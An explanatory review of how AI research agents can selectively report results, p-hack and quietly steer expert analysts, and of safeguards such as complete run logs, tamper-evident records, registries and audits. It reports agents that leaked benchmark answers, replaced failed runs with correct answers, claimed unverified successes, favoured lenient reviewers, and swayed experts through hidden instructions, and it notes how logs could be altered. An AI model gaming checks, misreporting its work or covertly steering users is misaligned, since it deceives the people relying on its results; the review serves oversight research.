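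An agent that adds one control variable at a time usually searches slowly, while one that switches to an unrelated outcome searches quickly. An agent may also finish all its analyses before choosing which one to report. Suppose it runs 100 independent analyses of data with no effect and reports the smallest p-value. That value will fall between 0.04 and 0.05 about 1.1% of the time, almost the same as the 1% for an honest analyst who runs a single test, and below 0.01 about 63% of the time. A collection of such reports would show no suspicious cluster of p-values just below 0.05, and most of the reports would look like strong findings.

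A bunching test of agents' papers can provide evidence of p-hacking but can't rule it out. Even a positive result would not identify which papers were wrong, because nobody knows the true effects of the policies. Replaying the agents on altered data, as Gunsilius and colleagues did, or reading complete logs would be more informative than p-values alone.

### Negative results and voluntary corrections

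Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers. Seven of the 11 people surveyed for the project had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the agents dropped marketable claims and reported negative results without being made to.

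This is evidence that agents don't always pursue a positive finding, especially because these agents were supposed to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. But two projects are too few to show that p-hacking is rare. If agents p-hacked in half of all such projects, there would still be a one in four chance of finding no p-hacking in either of the two.

The negative results were also poor. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets but presented the failures as substantive findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. The original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same weaknesses.

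The agents were less even-handed about reviews of their work than about their data. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get feedback from AI reviewers, and over dozens of rounds the agents' own reviewing process never recommended acceptance. An outside tool rated early drafts more favorably. The trade publication R&D World reports that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports.

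A much larger group of agents corrected some of its own mistakes. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, describes 936 agents that shared a preprint server for 12 weeks. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) dates the paper to 19 November 2026. People at 35 laboratories chose the topics and supplied the computers, but they were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and kept a ledger that linked reported numbers to output files.

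*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. Across all laboratories, only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, they were cited as often, so the agents had less reason to hide them than a researcher who needs a publishable finding.

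An agent acting as a journal editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious fault in each. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

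The corrections show that agents can find and admit errors when other agents can inspect their code. They don't show how many errors remained, and 42 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory made no correction of this kind. Running the code could expose most of the corrected errors, but not selective reporting.

Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed, so the low share of supported hypotheses does not show that the conclusions were sound. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar fault in their two projects. The model that Balani and Panda tested described an inconclusive result as a clean null when they pressed it for a significant one.

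A nonsignificant result is weak evidence against an effect when the study has low power. Suppose an effect is as likely to exist as not, and an agent runs an experiment with only 20% power. If the result is not significant, the probability that the effect exists falls only from 50% to 46%. An agent that then reports a negative finding has not hidden anything, but readers who believe it will be wrong almost half the time. Audits that look only for exaggerated positive results would count such a paper as an example of honest reporting.

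## Tests of whether reviewers and collaborators notice

The auditors who found faults in agents' papers could read the code and output files, and sometimes the full transcripts. Most people who have to decide whether to trust a result have less information. A journal reviewer usually gets only the paper. A scientist working with an agent sees more, but may not question each choice it suggests. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested people and AI reviewers in these positions.

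### Reviewing the method

Miao and colleagues needed to rule out bad statistics as the reason their agents with opposing personas reached opposing conclusions. They summarised each of the 160 reported analyses in a standard form listing the outcome, exposure, sample, controls, statistical model and method for calculating standard errors. They told an AI reviewer (GPT-5.4) to fail any analysis with an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 analyses (86%), and the rate barely changed across three runs of the review.

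They then drew 40 analyses at random, five for each persona on each question, and had three people with PhD-level training in statistics rate each one from its summary. The raters didn't know which persona had produced the analysis or that an AI agent had done the work. A majority of raters passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%).

Neither review could have caught selective reporting. Suppose one agent chooses a regression in advance and runs it once, while another runs 100 regressions, including that one, and reports only that one because it gave a welcome answer. Both produce the same summary, so a reviewer who has only the summary can't tell them apart.

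One of the published examples covers 32 countries and uses the survey waves of 1985, 1996 and 2006. A careful reviewer might ask why it leaves out 2016. The summary doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason, such as missing data, or tried 2016 and left it out because of the result.

The instructions also told reviewers to pass anything a competent researcher could defend, and explained that choosing a different measure, sample or model was not a mistake. The example summaries omit the estimate, so a reviewer could not become suspicious of a convenient result. This was a sensible way to test the methods, but the pass rates show only that most of the analyses were defensible, not that experts looked for selective reporting and missed it. A journal reviewer who sees the estimate and can demand further checks might be somewhat better at detecting it.

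The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas on any of the four questions (p > 0.48). With only 20 reports per persona on each question, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points, so the two sides' work may still have differed in quality. Even so, many reports from both sides passed review on every question.

Before the review that 86% of the reports passed, another agent checked each script and repaired its statistical inference where necessary, so the original scripts would probably have passed less often. But a user who wants a report that passes can request the same repairs, and at this pass rate would need fewer than 1.2 attempts on average.

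### How little the experts agreed

The experts often disagreed about which analyses were sound. Miao and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called AC1, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than its estimate of chance agreement. AC1 averaged 0.30 between pairs of experts and was 0.52 between the AI reviewer and the expert majority.

These figures are easier to judge as percentages. AC1 is

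(*p*<sub>a</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>a</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the allowance for chance, equal to 2π(1 − π) for an average pass rate of π. The experts' average pass rate was 69%, which makes *p*<sub>e</sub> about 43%. An AC1 of 0.30 then implies that two experts gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two reviewers who each passed 69% of the analyses at random would agree 57% of the time, so the experts' verdicts had little in common beyond a general tendency to pass.

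By the same arithmetic, all three experts agreed on only about 16 of the 40 analyses, and passed about 14 of those. A journal that required all three to approve would have accepted about 35% of the analyses, compared with 78% under majority rule. Which reports survived the stricter rule would have depended heavily on who reviewed them, and the rule would not have specifically targeted the reports that agents had selected most aggressively.

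The AI reviewer could not replace the experts either. It agreed with the expert majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, and the published figures imply that it passed five of the nine that most experts rejected.

### Checking the paper against the log

A reviewer who can see the discarded experiments can compare them with the reported one. Luo and colleagues tested how much this helps, using a language model as the auditor. They gave it 200 cases for each of four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, misusing metrics, and post-hoc selection. For each fault, half of the cases contained it and half did not. The model had to detect whether the fault was present, using either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

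Its overall accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, about chance, and 74% with the logs and code. The logs helped most with faults in the agent's decisions, including post-hoc selection, because they also contain the experiments with worse results that the paper leaves out. The code helped more where the agent had implemented or evaluated something incorrectly.

Post-hoc selection was harder to catch than the average fault. The table shows the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates, and the results of applying them to 1,000 hypothetical papers, 100 of which are faulty.

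| Post-hoc selection | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases flagged | 32% | 67% |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged | 25% | 27% |
| Faulty papers flagged, out of 100 | 32 | 67 |
| Sound papers flagged, out of 900 | 225 | 243 |
| Share of flagged papers truly at fault | 12% | 22% |

When the auditor sees only the paper, a flagged paper is hardly more likely to be at fault than any other, and 10% of all the papers are at fault. With the logs, the auditor catches 67 of the 100 faulty papers, twice as many as without them, but it also flags 243 honest ones. If an editor rejected every paper flagged this way, nearly four in five of the rejections would be wrong.

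The flags are more useful for deciding which papers to investigate. An editor who chose papers at random would need to examine ten, on average, to find one at fault, compared with about 4.6 if they chose from the flagged papers. For half of the flagged papers to be at fault, with detection still at 67%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 7%.

All of this depends on how common the fault is, which nobody knows. If half of all papers had it, 71% of the flags would be correct. Selection may affect most of the papers written by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, because the judges in those systems use test scores to choose experiments. If so, it would make more sense to inspect each program once than to screen its papers one by one.

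The 67% may not apply to ordinary papers, because Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults, and a planted fault may leave clearer evidence than one an agent commits during a long search. They had no natural cases of training on test data, for example, because neither of the two systems had done this in the earlier tests. The trial also used a single AI classifier from 2025, and a newer model might read the same logs more accurately. A better model's accuracy would improve much less if it saw only the paper and the paper did not mention the discarded experiments.

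Human readers also have trouble finding these faults. Shah told a research integrity conference in May 2026 that the faults in these systems were not obvious and took a lot of sleuthing to find, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Papers by several such systems have passed peer review, including one by The AI Scientist-v2 at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Acceptance does not show that the paper had any of these faults, but conferences mainly review the finished paper, and the AI auditor did no better than chance when it was given only that.

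### The expert beside the agent

An expert who works with an agent from the start should have an advantage over any later reviewer, because the expert can question choices as they come up. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert makes the important decisions.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They asked 50 causal inference practitioners to work with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, for about an hour. The participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

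The participants had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service. The board wanted to expand it if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but had not defined productivity. About 40% of the members had enrolled. The analysts faced four choices, each with two defensible options:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
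- whether to compare the farms' productivity levels with statistical adjustments, or to use difference-in-differences, which compares how productivity changed in the two groups
- whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told it to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data were clearly against it. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

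The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time, so a better measure of its influence is how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. That difference was 72 percentage points, which is what one would see if the analysts followed the agent in 72% of the choices and made the other 28% independently.

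Participants who had taken a side before the agent gave its opinion were 53 points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed.

According to 凤凰网, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's threshold. An agent could therefore influence the recommendation without arguing for it. A fifth coin flip gave each agent a preferred recommendation, but this had a smaller and less certain effect of 17 points (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agents' leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

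KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The late registration weakens the plan as a safeguard, especially for borderline results such as the 17 points, but it is unlikely to explain a 72-point difference between randomly assigned groups.

### What the experts' explanations left out

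When the participants explained their choices after the task, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This does not prove that the participants were unaware of its influence. People who have to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where those reasons came from, and the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agents persuaded people or people went along without being persuaded. Either way, the explanation gives readers no sign that a different coin flip would probably have led the same analyst to defend the other option. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives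 an incomplete picture of its influence.

Both options were defensible, so the participants were not careless or mistaken to follow a well-argued suggestion, and the trial does not show that experts would accept a bad one. The agents also did not choose which option to favor based on the results. But an agent that had tried both measures of productivity and preferred the more impressive answer could make the same honest-sounding case for it, and the expert could not tell from its arguments alone whether the reasons or the result came first.

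Experience seems to help with errors more than with choices of this kind. In Ma and colleagues' *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science thought aloud while they used an agent on a company's hiring assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the output, even though this meant finishing less. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, none of experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably changed how much people deferred, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

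The two findings are compatible. Checking an agent's work can expose a broken calculation, but checking the calculation will not show that yield per hectare was the wrong measure if that choice was reasonable. Both studies are small, and 50 participants are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience.

Knowing how AI works may not help much either. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

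The agents did seem to prevent ordinary mistakes. Serious flaws in method or coding appeared in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But only 11 people worked without AI, so the percentages represent about three flawed analyses out of 50 and six out of 11. Those 11 apparently chose to work without AI, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

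If errors fall while agents steer analysts toward the same choices, a literature could look more reliable than it is. When analysts would otherwise split evenly between two options, two independent teams will agree half the time. If both use agents that favor the same option, and each team chooses it 86% of the time, they will agree 76% of the time, and a reader may take this agreement as confirmation. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should present the best arguments for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Their results give some reason to doubt that asking first would help, since many participants who already had a view gave it up when the agent disagreed.

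### Which faults each overseer can reach

A competent reviewer can find an error in the reported analysis, such as treating thousands of respondents in one country as independent evidence about immigration. An auditor with the log could also find that the agent criticised a regression only after seeing an unfavourable result. The error rates in Luo and colleagues' trial were high enough that someone would still have to read the log before accusing anyone.

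An expert working with the agent could ask for a different measure of immigration before either of them has seen a result, which no later reviewer can do. But the expert would have to think of it, and most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial accepted the option their agent recommended. An auditor can find where this happened by comparing an analyst's written reasons with the agent's earlier messages in the transcript. This will reveal borrowed arguments even when the analyst does not mention the agent.

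A single transcript cannot show selection between sessions. The expert is often the only overseer who knows that earlier sessions existed, and may also have decided to discard them.

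## Recording every run

A full-run log records everything an agent executed. The agent can still run 40 analyses and report only three, but other people can use the log to find the other 37 and take them into account.

### What the log contains

An auditor needs enough detail to rerun any experiment and to put all of the experiments in order.

| Recorded item | What an auditor can check with it |
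|---|---|
| Full prompt, including text added by the software | Whether the user stated a belief or asked for a particular result |
| Model requested and model supplied | Whether all runs used the same model |
| Random seed and software versions | Whether a rerun should give the same number |
| Data version | Whether the agent changed the data between runs |
| Code | Which analysis the run performed |
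| Outputs and error messages | Which results the report omits |
| Start and end times | Whether a rule or reason came before the result |

The record of a run needs to include both the model requested and the one the provider reports, because a provider can change the model behind a name. TRACE, the testing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), records both. It also saves everything sent to the model at each step, so a researcher can see what the agent had read before it made a choice.

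Software versions are easy to neglect. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code and results) whose listed software still installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 reproduced the original result.

Failed runs belong in the log even though they have no result. A system can seem to improve if its hardest tasks crash and drop out of the average, so the benchmark in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) saves a record of every attempt. How failures are scored can even reverse a comparison. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,048 attempts by agents to write a program and counted each failure as a 10% loss. When they varied that penalty from zero to 20%, the tiny difference between two ways of choosing an idea moved from −0.065 to +0.065 accuracy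 points.

In the same experiment, recorded times show that Ning and colleagues fixed their selection at 12:28:58 on 2 October and began the final evaluation 73 seconds later, so the new results could not have influenced the selection. But they had registered their plan only on their own computers, so readers have to trust their records. They had also seen earlier final results for 12 of the 18 tasks.

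A complete log can still mislead if it records failed runs as successes. In a 65.5-hour rehearsal for *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), the investigators found more than a dozen false signals of success. One simulation had exited normally after a fatal input error. They decided to judge success from the output files instead.

### Who writes the log

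The easiest way to get a log is to ask the agent for one. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recommends logging everything and gives a prompt telling the agent to record its completed work, decisions and edited files after each session. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent keeps much fuller records under version control, which preserves earlier versions of each file. It commits its plans before the experiments that use them and marks which claims are exploratory. One command regenerates the reported numbers without calling an AI model.

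An agent's own log helps people follow the work, but the agent can leave things out of it, by accident or otherwise. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight tasks, although none passed verification. For an audit, the software that runs the agent's commands should write the log, because it handles every command whether or not the agent reports the result.

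K-Dense BYOK, an open-source research assistant, keeps both kinds of record. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions, while the application logs each of the agent's actions in a separate file. Each log entry lists the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files read or written. It also includes each file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents that changes if even one character changes.

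The application cannot track what happens inside a script, so it compares the project folder before and after each command. If two commands overlap and it cannot determine which one changed a file, it labels the link between the command and the file "inferred" instead of "observed". It labels a link "declared" if the only evidence is the agent's own statement.

Brueckner and colleagues, whose company makes the software, acknowledge that its log omits random seeds, software versions and work sent to remote computers, and stores only a shortened preview of any tool input above 4 kilobytes. The log therefore lacks several items from the table above.

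The log is also vulnerable because it is a file in the project folder. The agent has no tool for writing to it, but it can run commands with the user's permissions, and one of those commands could in principle alter the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a sealed recorder for agents, states that "A log anyone can edit is not evidence." A common defence is a hash chain, in which every entry contains the fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks all the later links. Someone who controls the whole file can still rebuild the chain, so the latest fingerprint has to go regularly to somebody else, such as a journal or a public archive.

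### Forty runs, three reported

An invented example shows how an auditor would use such a log. A city gives free breakfasts at randomly chosen schools, and an agent analyses whether this raised test scores. The agent reports three regressions, all on maths scores, with p-values of 0.004, 0.019 and 0.041. It calls the first the main result and the other two robustness checks.

The auditor starts by tracing the 0.004. The log links it to an output file from run 17, where a run is one fitted model within the agent's session. The file's fingerprint matches the recorded one, so the file has not changed since it was logged. The entry for run 17 also identifies the code, seed and data, and rerunning the code with that seed and data gives 0.004 again. The auditor could have done this much with an ordinary replication package.

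The auditor then counts the runs. The log has 40, of which four crashed and 36 produced an estimate.

| Test score | Pupils included | Finished runs | Significant benefit | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | All years | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths | Without 2022 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Reading | All years | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | Without 2022 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All finished runs | | 36 | 3 | 3 |

The agent reported all three runs that showed a significant benefit and no others. If its choice had nothing to do with the results, the chance of picking exactly those three out of 36 would be one in 7,140. Even if it had a good reason to prefer maths scores without 2022, the chance of picking those three from the eight runs that used them would be one in 56.

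The times and data fingerprints show how the agent dropped 2022. The first 12 runs all used the same data file, and none found a significant benefit. Two minutes after the twelfth, the agent wrote a new file without 2022, saying that the year's attendance records were incomplete. That may be true, but the agent kept 2022 in ten of its 16 reading analyses, which used the same attendance records, and it raised the problem only after those 12 runs. Someone reading the code for the three reported regressions would see none of this, because the agent removed the year in an earlier data-cleaning step.

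The auditor repairs and reruns the four crashed analyses, in case the agent abandoned them for a reason, and finds no significant benefit in any. With 40 analyses, a Bonferroni correction raises the smallest p-value from 0.004 to 0.16. This correction is too strict because many of the analyses are nearly the same. The auditor can calculate a more accurate one because the log contains all the code and the city assigned the breakfasts at random. They shuffle which schools got the breakfasts, run all 40 analyses on the shuffled data, and note the smallest p-value. They repeat this 1,000 times. If the smallest p-value is 0.004 or lower in 70 of the 1,000 repetitions, the corrected p-value is 0.07, about what 18 independent tests would give.

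A fair summary would be that 37 of 40 analyses showed no significant benefit and the strongest result had a corrected p-value of 0.07. Even 0.07 may be too low, because the correction does not account for forking paths. The two robustness checks add little evidence, since the agent picked them from the same search. The maths result would be worth testing on next year's pupils.

### Trackers, ledgers and evidence chains

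Most of the tools needed to record every run already exist. Experiment trackers save each run's settings, scores, code version and software. Provenance graphs connect runs with the data and intermediate files they used, and researchers can compare two graphs to find where a failed reproduction diverged. Data versioning keeps the exact files. But according to *Autonomous Research Agents*, trackers don't require anyone to compare their records with the finished paper, and they don't record steps taken outside the monitored software. Of the 24 systems the survey examined, 83% released their code but only 38% released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

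A record can also exist without reaching the reader. In July 2026, Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research tasks to their own system and two competitors. None of the result folders from Anthropic's Claude Science listed the software environment, although its documentation describes such a record inside the application.

The largest working example is the ledger kept by the 936 agents that shared a preprint server for 12 weeks. It linked 1.92 million reported numbers, or about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. Maier reports that agents recomputed main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

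Many conclusions were still wrong despite this impressive bookkeeping. A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. These tests overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of the 156 cases where the reviewer had called the problem major, and in 24 of the 120 called minor. The numbers in those studies presumably matched their files. The editor could not have tested the criticisms without the saved data, which is a good argument for keeping it.

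Several groups now build such links into the writing process. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) call theirs a chain of evidence. Every number must trace to a recorded output, every description of a method to the code, and every conclusion to the claims that support it. As the agent drafts a paper, it tags each claim with its source, and a separate program checks the tags. Scores matched a rerun in all 12 of the system's papers that could be checked, compared with 42% for one rival system.

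But the same system explores many solutions in parallel and writes up the one with the highest score. That is fine when the score is exact, as when the task is to find the cheapest network route. If chance affects the score, the chain of evidence may accurately trace the result to a run that scored highest by luck. Traceability protects against invented and mismatched numbers, but readers also need a record of the other attempts.

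*OmniScientist* (2026) describes software that rejects a draft if a reported number never appeared in real code output, or if the headline relies on an analysis that the agent has demoted elsewhere. Over 36 runs of the whole system, only one rejection concerned a number's origin. Two-thirds concerned the selection of results, typically because the agent had run many analyses and still presented a non-significant one as a finding. These agents oversold weak results more than they hid them, but a check limited to the origin of numbers would have passed nearly all the rejected drafts.

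*RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting integrity problems in agents' work, includes a more direct check. Its checklist covers whether unfavourable results, including runs that stopped early, appear both in the report and in its abstract or headline. The abstract or headline requirement matters because an agent can disclose 37 failures in an appendix that few people read.

In *Symposium*, Pratt (2026) proposes a permanent record for all of a laboratory's agents. Nobody can alter a published entry, so an agent corrects a mistake by publishing a new entry that names the old one and explains the change. Agents may cite as evidence only what an entry's publisher has declared to be evidence. The record prevents quiet revisions, but the agents still decide what to publish, so the laboratory would also need a complete log of every run to show what they left out.

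### Registering a study before its first run

All of these systems start recording once the work is under way. If a team can delete a whole log and start again, readers will see only the attempts it kept. The remedy is to register each study with an outside body before the first run, so that an abandoned study leaves an entry with no result.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a procedure for certifying agents' discoveries. The team first registers the task, model, tools, budget, statistical analysis, and rules for stopping and selecting a result. After the agent finishes, its result must beat a baseline by a set margin on data the agent has never seen. New agents then get the same starting information and budget, but not the original agent's experimental results. If any of them reaches the same score, the claim fails because the original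 agent's research was not necessary to achieve it.

If none of *n* new agents succeeds, the procedure puts an upper limit on the probability that another would:

1 − α<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

where α is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. With 96 failed attempts and α = 0.01, the limit is 4.7%. Two machine-learning results passed this test. When agents repeated the research with real feedback, though, they reached the original score in only 9 of 30 attempts for one and 16 of 30 for the other, so a certified result may still be partly luck.

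The rule most relevant to selective reporting is that every audit counts once it has started. The team divides its total permitted error rate among the planned audits beforehand, and an abandoned or failed audit uses up its share. With a total of 5% and five planned audits, each might get 1%, and a team that hid four failures could not claim the full 5% for the fifth. To enforce this, Ning and colleagues want an independent authority to hold the registrations and the model provider to supply records that would reveal unreported starts. They ran all the audits themselves, and no such authority has issued a certificate yet.

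### What journals require

Journal rules mostly cover the analyses that authors chose to report. The February 2026 version of the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to deposit their data, their cleaning code and the programs that produce their results. The agent in the breakfast example could comply fully by depositing the three regressions and the cleaning script, with no record of the other 37. The association does require authors to register randomised trials.

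*Use of AI by Authors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires authors to state whether they used AI and describe how. The journal *Integrative and Comparative Biology* goes a little further. Its policy, reproduced in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, allows it to ask authors for their prompts. A prompt would reveal a request for a significant result, but not how many times the agent tried to get one.

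Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs of the entire process, because an AI auditor detected faults much better when it had them. Bertran and colleagues want authors to publish prompts as routinely as code and data. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) holds scientists responsible for overseeing their agents, disclosing what the agents contributed and answering for the results, but leaves the duty to audit the agents to future research.

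### What a log can miss

The most serious gap is selection between sessions. A user can run ten sessions and submit only one, with a complete and accurate log of that session. If its corrected p-value is 0.02, a Bonferroni correction for all ten sessions would raise it to 0.2, but a reader who does not know about the other nine cannot make that correction.

Someone outside the session has to count the sessions. Model providers already meter requests for billing and could certify how many sessions an account ran on a project. A user could get around this by switching providers, using a colleague's account or running an open-weight model on a private computer. Universities and companies could count sessions across providers, but only on machines they control. For sensitive data, the archive that holds the data could count sessions most reliably by letting agents work only on its own servers.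 Each method makes it harder to hide attempts, but none would catch a person determined to cheat who analyzes a public dataset on a laptop.

Exploratory work can also happen before logging starts. A user who has already plotted the data in a spreadsheet may give the agent a single, well-chosen question, and the log will show only one analysis. Registration helps if it includes the date the user first had access to the data. For public datasets that date means little, and the reader has to rely on the user's word.

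A log also omits choices the agent never considered. If every run measures immigration as a share of the population, the log won't show that yearly arrivals would have given a different answer. It also won't show what the agent would have done with different data, but it preserves the prompt, model and code an auditor needs for a replay like those of Gunsilius and colleagues.

The reasons an agent records may not be the ones that drove its choices. Brueckner and colleagues cite research showing that models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. But an auditor does not need to know what the agent was thinking. In the breakfast example, the evidence was that the agent raised its objection to 2022 after the results and applied it inconsistently, which would be true whatever reasons it had recorded.

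Nobody will read most of these logs from beginning to end, and the AI auditors that could read them make mistakes, as Luo and colleagues' test showed. But ordinary code can do much of the work, such as counting the runs, matching reported numbers to output files, and listing the significant results that the report includes or omits. An AI model could then read the passages around suspicious choices, and a person could check its findings before accusing anyone.

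Privacy is harder to reconcile with publishing logs, because prompts and outputs may contain patients' records or trade secrets. The American Economic Association already has rules for a similar problem. Authors who cannot publish their data must still publish their code, preserve the data for at least five years, and say whether they can share the data privately with the journal's data editor or an outside replicator. A journal could treat logs similarly by publishing the number of runs, their times and the file fingerprints, and letting an approved auditor read the rest. The auditor could use the fingerprints to confirm that the files had not changed.

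### Two decades of trial registries

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol the first patient. The registry entry names the outcomes the researchers will measure, so anyone can compare these with the outcomes in the published paper.

Researchers still leave planned outcomes out of trial reports. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added more than five new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Researchers also leave some trials entirely unreported. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that researchers had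 reported results on time for only 41% of the trials that American law required them to report, and had reported results at all for 64%.

Registration probably still helped. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the American government. Before 2000, when registration became a requirement for such trials, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 afterwards. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but we would expect such a drop if researchers had less freedom to choose a favourable outcome.

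A registry for agents would have to display all of a user's registrations on the same question next to any result. An agent's session may cost two dollars, so a user could register hundreds of studies and publish only the one that worked. Medicine doesn't have this problem because a clinical trial costs too much to repeat ten times in secret.

Trial registries depend on researchers to enter their results months later, and many never do. The software that runs an agent could send the log to a registry as soon as the session ended, whatever the result. Journals would still have to compare each paper with its entry and act on any discrepancies, which the medical journals in *COMPare* often failed to do.

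## Fixing the analysis in advance and mapping the alternatives

A log lets readers see an agent's search after it has happened. Researchers can also prevent the search by committing to one analysis beforehand, or run every defensible analysis and report the whole range of results.

### Preregistration and data that already exist

To preregister a study, a researcher files a dated plan with a registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework. The plan names the hypothesis, the outcome, the rules for excluding observations, the sample size and the statistical test. The researcher then collects the data and runs the planned test. Because the data did not influence the choice of analysis, the test keeps its intended false-positive rate. The researcher can still explore the data, but readers can tell which results came from the plan.

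Thomas and colleagues point out that this protection depends on the data not existing when the researcher commits to a plan. Agents often work on public datasets that have been online for years, and a registry records when a plan was filed but not what the researcher had already done. An agent can fit 100 models in minutes, as in the persona experiment by Miao and colleagues. A researcher could run such a search, register the most impressive model as a plan, and "confirm" it the same day. The confirmation would always succeed because running the same code on the same data gives the same p-value.

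A researcher can also spoil a plan without meaning to. Gunsilius and colleagues note that coding agents typically read a lot about the data before they settle on a hypothesis, so a plan drafted by an agent with access to the files may already reflect their contents. Writing the complete analysis into the prompt without consulting the data would prevent this. But Gunsilius and colleagues object that it would remove the flexibility that makes agents useful, and that people seldom use agents this way.

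The same weakness affects experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, because a researcher can cheaply rerun the whole experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for such studies and calls on journals, conferences and funders to make preregistration standard.

### Preregistering for the next language model

Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, which adds more forking paths. Suppose a researcher asks a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a diet programme. If the labels from the first prompt show no effect, the researcher can reword the prompt, change the temperature or switch models, and report only the version that shows an effect.

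In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a result. For 94.4% of hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination they tried produced a statistically significant effect. For nearly every hypothesis, some combination also gave the correct answer, so a reader who sees a single result can't tell whether it is correct.

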